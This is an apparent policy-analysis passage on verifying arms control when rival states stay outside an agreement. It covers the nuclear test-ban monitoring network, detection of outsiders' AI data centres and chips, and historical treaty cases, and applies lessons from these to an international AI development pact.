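The network uses four kinds of station. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations monitor the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Many seismic stations are arrays of sensors spread over several kilometres. When analysts combine the recordings, a real signal adds up while much of the random noise cancels out. In theory, an array of 16 sensors can detect a signal four times weaker than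 a single sensor could, as Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

Seismic data give the time, place and approximate size of an explosion, but they can't prove that it was nuclear. To prove that, the network has to detect radioactive material, usually xenon gas, which may take weeks to escape from the ground and reach a station. Analysts then use atmospheric models to trace the gas back to its source.

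North Korea never signed the treaty, but the network detected all six of its declared tests. The yields in the table are estimates by Yao and colleagues (2018), as listed in core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) | What the network recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.5 | Signals at 22 stations, and xenon two weeks later |
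| 25 May 2009 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | Signals at 61 stations, but no xenon |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | Signals at 96 stations, with xenon reported ten weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | An event similar in place and size to the 2013 test |
| 9 September 2016 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | The largest test up to then |
| 3 September 2017 | 109 ± 49 | Signals at more than 100 facilities |

The network detected North Korea's nuclear tests without a sensor in the country. A station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected xenon from the 2006 test, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, and stations in Japan and Russia detected xenon from the 2013 test. The network also became more precise as it grew. The CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) reports that analysts located the 2006 test to within an area of 880 square kilometres and the 2013 test, which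 was also larger, to within 181.

A test's size is harder to establish than its place and time. A later study described in AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019) put the 2017 test at about 250 kilotons, more than twice the estimate in the table. Governments could therefore agree that North Korea had tested a bomb but still disagree about how powerful it was.

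North Korea was also easy to monitor in one respect, because it announced its tests, so its record doesn't show how well the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide. It is still encouraging that the network detected the first test, when only 60 per cent of it was operating. The test's yield was close to 500 tonnes, which the CTBTO gives as the network's approximate detection threshold today.

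### The dispute over a small event in 2020

A dispute between the United States and China, neither of which has ratified the treaty, shows what can happen below that threshold. On 6 February 2026, DiNanno alleged in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* that China had conducted secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its shock waves.

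The speech contained no seismic data. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 from the direction of Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

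On the day of the speech, the CTBTO said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February it added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said its data couldn't establish their cause. By its coordinates, the events were about 60 km apart. The two statements are consistent, but neither rules out a test. China's ambassador in Vienna nevertheless cited the first statement in his rebuttal, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

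Independent experts couldn't settle the matter either. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal with some features of an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when the data come from a single good station, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that a search of several geological databases found no seismic event at the site on the day of the alleged test.

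Decoupling could explain a weak signal. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, it can make an explosion in salt look up to 70 times smaller, and one in hard rock 20 to 40 times smaller. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock, where a decoupled test of 400 tonnes would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. That is far below the network's usual threshold, but the network might still detect such a test at a known site. A 2020 report that Liang quotes says that comparing new signals with recordings of earlier events there may reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less. Kitov notes that radioactive gas can also seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismic stations missed.

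More sensitive analysis may not end such a dispute. Kitov used recordings of past events as templates to search three days of data from the region around Lop Nur and found 30 possible events, whereas the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists one. The timing of the 30 events suggests that most came from mining or other industry, but analysts would still have to check each one. Members could send inspectors to a suspicious site only once the treaty is in force.

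A missed nuclear test matters more when the tester can learn more from it. The National Academies thought explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while explosions between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help a state improve its designs. Members of an AI agreement would similarly have to compare the smallest project they can detect with the smallest one that would be dangerous.

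### Finding an outsider's data centres and chips

Large data centres used to train AI systems need a lot of power and cooling. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A site of this size can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 of these chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

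The 10-megawatt figure comes from one small public study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a state outside the agreement may also be hiding its sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that, if it is, members can't rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Power use is a weaker clue. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines, some drawing far more than 10 megawatts. A state outside the agreement could also generate its own electricity, which would keep a site out of the utility's records.

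*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. If those companies are in member states, members can also track the chips they sell to states that have not joined. The public data behind *How to Catch a GPU* attribute 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to a particular company, but members can still use this figure to estimate China's total computing power. About a million chips worldwide may have no traceable owner, which puts a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

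Sales records have several gaps:

- **Existing stocks.** Chips that an outsider bought before the records began, smuggled in or made itself don't appear in them.
- **Rented computing.** The records show who bought a chip but not who is using it. Members can make their own cloud companies report foreign customers, but can't do the same to companies in another non-member country.
- **Distributed training.** Several small data centres may be able to train one model together. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have 100,000 between them, although each would be below the size that satellites reliably detect.

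Algorithmic research is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier would probably need more chips eventually.

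Members may learn more from tracking researchers than from tracking chips. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, so members could watch whom an outsider hires, what its scientists publish and when they stop publishing. These clues will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. Members can also test any model an outsider releases, which shows the minimum the outsider is capable of but not what it is withholding.

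False alarms are also a problem, particularly for small sites. Suppose analysts screen 20,000 buildings in C, five of which are secret data centres. Even if they find all five and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the others, they will have about 205 suspect buildings, and only one in 41 will be a data centre. Inspectors could visit these buildings in a member state, but in C the members would have to spy on them or remain unsure which were data centres.

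### Which verification methods work on an outsider

Most methods in the recent surveys assume that the watched state cooperates. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each verify a member's compliance, and list only national intelligence as possibly feasible without the member's cooperation. They treat satellite images, which are less robust, as a supplement. Of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue, 17 apply to organisations or chips that a state has already declared. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification needs some participation from the countries it covers.

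The table applies the surveys' findings to a state outside the agreement.

| Method | Does it work on an outsider? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and resident auditors | No | The host has to admit them |
| Network taps and power sensors in data centres | No | Somebody has to install and protect them on site |
| Security or location features in chips | Only on chips sold with them | The owner may tamper with them or disconnect the chip |
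| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | Small, disguised or underground sites |
| Aerial images | Rarely | The outsider can close its airspace |
| Electricity records | Rarely | They need the utility's help |
| Chip sales and factory records | Yes, if the suppliers are in member states | Existing stocks, smuggling and domestic production |
| Vibration and sound sensors | Only close to a suspected site | They can confirm a suspicion but can't search a country |
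| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Members can't protect people who are still there |
| Interviews | Only with people who have left or travel abroad | They may know little or lie |
| Spying and intercepted communications | Yes | Results are uncertain and hard to share |

Members could improve some of these methods without the outsider's agreement. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum that extends to their families. For comparison, the US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering money and asylum might attract a worried engineer in C, but also people with invented stories.

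The methods that work best for watching a state that has not joined mostly measure its capability, such as its chips, buildings and electricity. They reveal much less about its restraint or safety practices. For example, a satellite image of a new data centre can't show whether the state will use it to train a dangerous model, test one or serve customers.

### When a clearer view calms members, and when it alarms them

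Inspection among members can leave C well informed about A and B while they know little about C. Monitoring C reduces this imbalance. In the earlier models of races, this can make states more or less careful, depending on the gap that monitoring reveals.

Our own extension of the earlier example with one visible member shows how seeing the outsider affects safety. The member has a capability of 0.9, and enmity is again 0.9. If the member can't see the outsider's capability, it chooses a safety level of about 0.53. If both can see each other's capability, the leader's safety level is the gap between their capabilities divided by enmity, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues when the better performer always wins.

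| Outsider's capability | Winner's safety if only the member is visible | Winner's safety if both are visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 (the member wins) | 0.67 (the member wins) |
| 0.6 | 0.24 (the outsider wins) | 0.33 (the member wins) |
| 0.85 | 0.49 (the outsider wins) | 0.06 (the member wins) |

In the first row, the member takes more care after learning that the outsider is far behind. In the last row, it cuts its safety almost to nothing after learning that the outsider is just behind it. In the middle row, the race becomes safer even though the member becomes less careful (its safety falls from 0.53 to 0.33), because the member now beats an outsider that would have won by taking even greater risks.

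The example assumes that the outsider knows how much the member can see. If members watch C secretly, the monitoring can't reassure or deter it, and C will go on behaving as though they can't see it. Members may still have good reasons for secrecy, since C could hide its sites better if it knew how they had found them.

Members may also see a build-up that they can't limit. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found three new fields of missile silos in China, which New START didn't cover. DiNanno later cited the silos in arguing that it would be irresponsible to extend limits with Russia alone. The images gave the United States a more accurate picture of China's programme, but they also strengthened the argument against limiting US forces.

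Ambiguous evidence can also cause alarm. DiNanno used the alleged Chinese tests to explain President Trump's instruction to start testing "on an equal basis". *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that resuming tests would risk reciprocal tests and an arms race. Members of an AI agreement could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence would justify relaxing their limits and publishing enough data for others to check their claims.

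### Sharing the cost of watching

A small agreement has many outsiders to watch and few members to pay for it. Suppose n states could develop the technology, k of them are members, and watching each outsider costs c. If the members split the bill equally, each pays:

c × (n − k) / k

If watching each outsider costs c and members split the total equally, then in a group of ten states, nine members would each pay about 0.11c to watch the one outsider. Five members would each pay c to watch five outsiders. Two members would each pay 4c to watch eight, which is 36 times as much as each of the nine would pay.

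The effort of watching outsiders could undo a pact that is only just worthwhile. In the earlier ten-state example, four members each gained 0.5 from holding back. If watching one outsider takes effort worth 0.1, sharing the work reduces each member's gain by 0.15, to 0.35. If the four don't trust one another's intelligence and each watches all six outsiders itself, each loses 0.6 and would be better off without the pact.

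Some monitoring costs don't depend on how many states stay outside an agreement. A satellite can photograph many countries, and the test-ban network covers the whole world regardless of who has joined the treaty. But such systems still cost each state less when more states contribute. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed the test-ban treaty, according to the CTBTO (2026), and the network has been able to use stations in several of North Korea's neighbours. Members of a small AI pact would have fewer places for sensors and fewer companies whose records they could check. Without Taiwan, for example, they might not see the order records of the company that makes most advanced AI chips.

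A member with large intelligence agencies, such as the United States, would probably watch its rivals whether or not it had joined a pact. Its partners could then save most of the expense of monitoring, but they would have to trust its findings. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty verifying national intelligence. If the United States told its partners that C had a hidden data centre and that they should all relax their limits, the partners might not be able to tell whether the claim was true or the United States just wanted to race.

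## What happened when past agreements left a rival outside

In 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised their agreed limit on the size of battleships because Japan, which had left the naval treaties, wouldn't tell them what it was building. Japan had exceeded the old limit, but they had no proof. Governments later faced similar choices over nuclear tests, missiles and landmines. Only the missile treaty provided for thorough inspection, so these four cases are better evidence about restraint while a rival stays outside than about inspection.

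### The naval treaties and Japan

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists heavy cruiser allowances of 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but didn't accept these limits, so the three members added an escape clause, Article 21. If an outsider's new ships materially affected a member's security, that member could exceed its limits after telling the other two how large an increase it needed and why. The other two could then expand in proportion.

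The members first used this "escalator clause" to keep old ships in service, a much smaller step than building new ones. The diplomatic papers listed in the U.S. Department of State's *Retention of naval tonnage* show that all three kept extra tonnage in 1936 under Article 21 and Article 17, which allowed some transfers between types of ship.

According to EBSCO, Japan resented having a smaller allowance than the United States and Britain under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and renounced it on 29 December 1934. That treaty and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 lapsed at the end of 1936. In March 1936, the United States, Britain and France had signed a replacement that limited the size of each ship and its guns but not the number of ships. Battleships could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan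 hadn't accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan didn't accept it, so the limit rose.

Article 25, a broader escape clause, applied if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship above the limits. A member could then depart from the treaty as far as it thought its security required, but it had to notify the other members and consult them about keeping the departure small.

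Treaty members couldn't inspect one another's shipyards. They exchanged building plans and described each ship before laying its keel. The preamble to the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, lists this exchange of information as one of the treaty's purposes. A false declaration could go unnoticed for years. Germany accepted the treaty's size limit in a 1937 agreement with Britain, then declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it displaced nearly 42,000.

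Japan declared nothing, and in November 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato behind screens that hid the work. The ship would displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. In February 1938 the three members asked Japan to assure them that it wasn't exceeding their limits, but Japan declined. By 1 April the United States had formally notified Britain, France and the British Dominions that it would invoke the escape clause, according to the Press Association's *Naval Force*.

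After three months of talks, the British navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament on 30 June that the new limit was 45,000 tons and the maximum gun size would stay at 16 inches (Hansard, 1938). Not all members used the extra allowance. France had said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, Britain planned ships of about 40,000 tons, and the United States designed its Iowa class at 45,000.

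The members correctly suspected that Japan was over the limit, but they had little idea by how much. Yamato was about 19,000 tons heavier than their new maximum. A clause let them respond to an outsider, but they had to guess how large a response they needed.

Japan used the American decision to invoke the escape clause as a justification for building larger ships. According to the Press Association's *Navy Strength*, the Domei news agency reported that Japanese naval circles regretted the decision, and that Japan would have to build bigger ships if ships of over 35,000 tons were actually built. But *Yamato* had already been under construction for almost five months, so the escape clause can't have caused Japan to build it, although American plans may have strengthened Japan's wish for more such ships.

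The clause worked fairly well among the members. They kept a common limit, and France kept to the old one for the time being, whereas a complete withdrawal by the United States might have ended both arrangements. But the clause was tested only briefly, because war broke out in Europe in September 1939, more than three years before the treaty was due to end.

### Nuclear tests by France and China

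The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal moratorium on nuclear tests in late 1958. France, which hadn't joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that further French tests might force it to resume its own. It resumed on 1 September, although France hadn't tested again since the warning and neither the United States nor Britain had broken the moratorium, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The Soviet Union may have had other reasons to resume, but because France was outside the moratorium, it could cite French tests as a justification in advance.

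The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides thought they could already detect violations without inspectors. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Members could also detect atmospheric tests by France and China, which had not joined, from abroad, decades before the present test-ban monitoring network existed.

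France and China had their own reasons to stay outside. France said it would keep testing until there was an agreement on nuclear disarmament, including an end to weapons production. Mao Zedong had ordered a Chinese bomb programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Soviet help began to break down in 1959, and China continued without it.

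US president John F. Kennedy hoped to use the test ban treaty against China's nuclear programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that he told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of the negotiations was "to halt or delay" a Chinese atomic capability. In July he had his envoy, Averell Harriman, ask Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He predicted that having the bomb would make China "more restrained", and he wouldn't isolate China while France was also refusing the treaty. Having two states outside the treaty made it harder to put pressure on either.

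China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a year after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* counts 23 Chinese tests in the atmosphere. France had been testing underground in Algeria, where the Nuclear Weapons Databook lists 13 such tests between 1961 and 1966. It then moved to the Pacific and carried out 44 atmospheric tests by 1974. Algeria's independence probably had more to do with the move than the treaty did. Still, France spent eight years testing in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout, after its rivals had stopped.

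Kennedy had told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. The treaty provided a legal way to do so, because a member can leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, according to the text reproduced by NTI. The United States remained in the treaty.

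Chinese and French tests in the atmosphere gave the United States and the Soviet Union little reason to leave the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, because both could go on developing weapons by testing underground. According to Atomic Archive, only 215 of the 1,030 American tests and 219 of the 715 Soviet tests took place in the atmosphere.

American officials had also become less worried about China. In October 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. The United States could strike China, which couldn't strike back. He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious and thought Washington could offset most of the bomb's political effects by reassuring its allies.

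Other officials were still considering force, including air attacks and dropping Taiwanese commandos near the nuclear sites. In April 1964 Johnson finished another study, which found that an attack might delay China's program by four or five years but could miss unknown sites and provoke retaliation. American intelligence was incomplete. Analysts had expected China to use plutonium and were startled when the bomb it tested in October 1964 used uranium. Burr and Richelson conclude that President Lyndon Johnson had tacitly decided to accept the Chinese bomb.

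Both outsiders eventually stopped atmospheric tests, France in 1974 and China in 1980, according to the United Nations. Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which indicated in June 1973 that France should avoid tests that caused fallout on their territory. The ICJ's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* records that France stayed away from the hearings and held another series of tests in 1974, but announced that it would be the last in the atmosphere. France carried out 111 underground tests in the Pacific from 1975 to 1988. Foreign pressure may well have mattered, but France gave way once it could continue its programme underground.

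### The INF Treaty, Russia and China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. The treaty bound no other countries except some former Soviet republics that took on Soviet obligations. China, the most important outsider, went on to build a large force of such missiles.

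Inspections were thorough at first. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that the United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry them out. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. But the right to inspect expired in 2001, after which both countries had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

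In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had allegedly concealed the violation. He said Russia first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles that weren't meant to be launched from the ground. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. An observer had to connect the two sets of tests to see that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and said the missile's range was below the limit, but NATO governments supported the American finding.

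The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. Its formal reason was Russia's breach, and the Dutch think tank HCSS (2024) also describes the withdrawal as following a Russian violation. But President Trump had also mentioned China when he announced in October 2018 that he planned to leave. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. The day after the treaty ended, US defence secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to put new intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

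China's absence from the INF Treaty probably wasn't enough by itself to end it. The United States stayed in the treaty for more than a decade after China's missile build-up was well under way in the mid-2000s. It also stayed for five years after accusing Russia of a violation, while it tried to bring Russia back into compliance. The alleged violation gave the United States a legal case for leaving and the support of its allies. China's missiles provided neither, because China wasn't bound by the treaty, but they gave the United States more to gain from being free to build such missiles itself. It is impossible to know whether the United States would have left over Russia alone.

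Outsiders may also have contributed to Russia's alleged violation. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that other countries near Russia were acquiring the missiles it had given up. That October, Russia and the United States invited other states to accept the same ban, but no major missile power did. The treaty had no equivalent of the naval escape clause, so members couldn't agree to deploy a limited number of missiles in response to an outsider. A member that felt threatened could accept the situation, cheat, or leave on six months' notice.

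The argument over China continued when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States wanted future limits to include China, but China still refused. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* explored agreements between the United States and China and among all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Another possibility is a treaty between the United States and Russia with a clause like Article 25, which could keep their limits in place until China built beyond an agreed level.

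### Landmines and Russia's neighbours

The Mine Ban Treaty took effect in 1999. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, the kind a person sets off. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed outside. Members report each year on the mines they hold and the number they have destroyed. They can ask one another for explanations and vote to send a fact-finding mission, but there are no routine inspections.

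Some states outside the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty have still partly limited their use or export of anti-personnel mines. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992 and has hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991. In 2014 it limited their use to the Korean peninsula. It dropped that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022, and decided in November 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The treaty can't have caused the export ban, which came five years before it opened for signature. The treaty may have had more influence on later American restraint, because many of the allies that American forces operate with had joined, but the United States abandoned parts of that restraint when it saw a military need.

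Russia has used mines on a large scale since invading Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

Russia never joined the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so its absence can't explain why several of its neighbours decided to leave in 2025. By then, they thought a Russian attack was more likely. Finland had joined the treaty only in 2012, and by the end of 2015 it had destroyed about a million mines, believing other weapons could do the same job. By 2025 it had also joined NATO and gained more powerful allies, but its government still wanted mines to slow an invasion, so the expected substitutes did not keep it in the treaty.

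Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a member. Its border is short and in the far north, so it may need mines less, but its choice suggests that governments facing the same outsider can judge the threat differently. Most members are far from Russia and had even less reason to leave.

The terms of withdrawal may have encouraged early exits. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war when it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. The wartime rule prevents members from abandoning the ban when they are most tempted to, but it also gives a government that expects an attack good reason to leave while it is still at peace.

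### Threats, substitutes and flexible terms

The four cases differ in how much the outsider could threaten members, whether members had another way to defend themselves, and how far members could adjust their obligations.

| Treaty | Threat from the outsider | Substitute for what members gave up | Ways to adjust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London naval treaty of 1936 | High in the Pacific | Few, in the view of navies that relied on battleships | Raise the limit after consultation | Members raised it together |
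| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Low at first | Underground tests | Withdraw on three months' notice | Members stayed |
| INF Treaty | High in East Asia | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Withdraw on six months' notice | The United States left after 31 years |
| Mine Ban Treaty | High for states bordering Russia | Other weapons and, for some, allies | Withdraw on six months' notice, but not during a war | Five neighbours of Russia left and most members stayed |

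The threat an outsider poses seems to matter more than its absence from the agreement. China built nuclear weapons, as Kennedy had most feared, but the test ban survived because a few Chinese bombs couldn't overturn American superiority. Russia's neighbours stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty without Russia for years before they left.

Good substitutes for what a treaty bans can keep members in it, but they can also reduce what it achieves. Underground tests let the superpowers accept the test ban while continuing their weapons programmes. The INF Treaty did not restrict missiles on ships and aircraft, which helped the United States tolerate China's build-up for a long time. By the late 2010s some American officials no longer considered these missiles an adequate replacement for the banned ground-launched ones.

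Flexible terms helped the naval powers respond to Japan without abandoning all their limits. However, these powers shared a rival and had fairly friendly relations. Similar terms in the INF Treaty might have led Washington and Moscow to dispute which missiles were meant for China and which for each other.

Four cases are too few to separate these influences. The test ban, for instance, had both a weak outsider and an excellent substitute, so it is hard to tell which kept the members in.

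### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty change behaviour?

Researchers have more data on the NPT, because almost every country has had to decide whether to join it. The treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and requires the other members to do without them and admit international inspectors. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Only one country, North Korea, has withdrawn. Supporters argue that the treaty makes cheating harder by spreading information about members' programmes, and that it strengthens domestic opposition to building a bomb.

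Because states choose whether to join, comparing members with non-members can make a treaty look highly effective even when it has changed nothing. Suppose that 20 out of 100 states want a bomb, half of those 20 eventually start a programme, and the treaty has no effect on any state. If 76 of the uninterested states and four of the interested ones join, two of the 80 members will start programmes, or 2.5 per cent. Eight of the 20 states outside the treaty will do so, or 40 per cent.

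Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in a 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT. They then matched cases in which a country was a member with very similar cases in which a country wasn't. This let them compare members with outsiders that had looked about equally willing to join.

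Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. If those chances stayed constant and each year were independent, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb within ten years, compared with 11 per cent of the members. Earlier findings were less consistent. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarise, six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

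The matching can't completely remove the selection problem, because a state that secretly wants nuclear weapons may look just like one that doesn't. CSIS also notes that few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and that historians disagree about when many secret programmes began and ended. Reclassifying a few cases can therefore change the results. But Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that any factor they had missed would need quite a large influence to reverse the direction of their finding.

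Some states that joined would not have complied without the treaty. CSIS describes a government that wants a bomb but joins because of pressure from allies or the promise of civilian nuclear technology. Inspections and the threat of sanctions then hold it back. One government can also join and constrain the next. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* groups the explanations for joining under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. The selection objection is weaker where states join mainly because of pressure or benefits, since some of them would otherwise have wanted the option of a bomb.

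The study estimates what joining did to members, not what the treaty did to states that stayed outside. If outsiders felt safer because their neighbours had given up the bomb, they may have started fewer programmes, and the difference between members and outsiders would then understate the treaty's full effect. It would overstate the effect if the treaty alarmed outsiders and led some of them to start programmes. So even a perfect estimate for members wouldn't show whether the NPT made India or Pakistan more or less likely to build nuclear weapons.

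### Strong verification and political balance

In a more recent study, *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues examined whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 arms control agreements using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

Wan and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 to 100, based on six features. They gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access for inspectors. They gave less weight to whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover, and the least to inspectors' independence and provisions for satellites and other national means of monitoring.

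| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons and has no inspections. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted strict inspections and could insist on them. Agreements among many states have usually had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

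This suggests that two leading states might accept intrusive inspections from each other in an AI agreement, but that adding members to leave fewer outsiders could weaken those inspections. The evidence for this trade-off is limited, since 31 agreements are a small sample and treaties with many members differ from two-party treaties in other ways. The scores also depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, although readers can change them in an online tool.

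An agreement with a high score can still collapse, and its inspections may already have ended. The INF Treaty scores 53.74 for its design, but its inspections had stopped years before the United States accused Russia of cheating. Under the Iran deal, international inspectors at first confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States still left in 2018, according to Wasil and colleagues, partly because the deal didn't cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its role in regional conflicts.

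For AI, Wan and colleagues think reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events are more feasible than deep access to models and training data. They expect any oversight of frontier AI to remain selective and less intrusive than the strongest nuclear inspections, though they say strong political support could change this.

### What carries over to AI

The test ban covered only the tests that its members could already monitor, which left them free to test underground. An AI agreement could likewise begin with the large data centres that members can find and check. But its members would have to watch for an equivalent of underground testing. If they capped large training runs and moved their efforts to better algorithms, the agreement might be easy to sustain with a rival outside it and still do little to slow the development of dangerous systems.

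Members of an AI pact might also borrow the graduated response from the naval treaties. If C passed an agreed threshold, they could raise their own cap by a limited amount and keep their inspections. They would need to act much faster than the naval powers did. Yamato took four years to enter service, so three months of talks used up little of the time available. Finke's fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so members would probably have to agree on the size of each response in advance.

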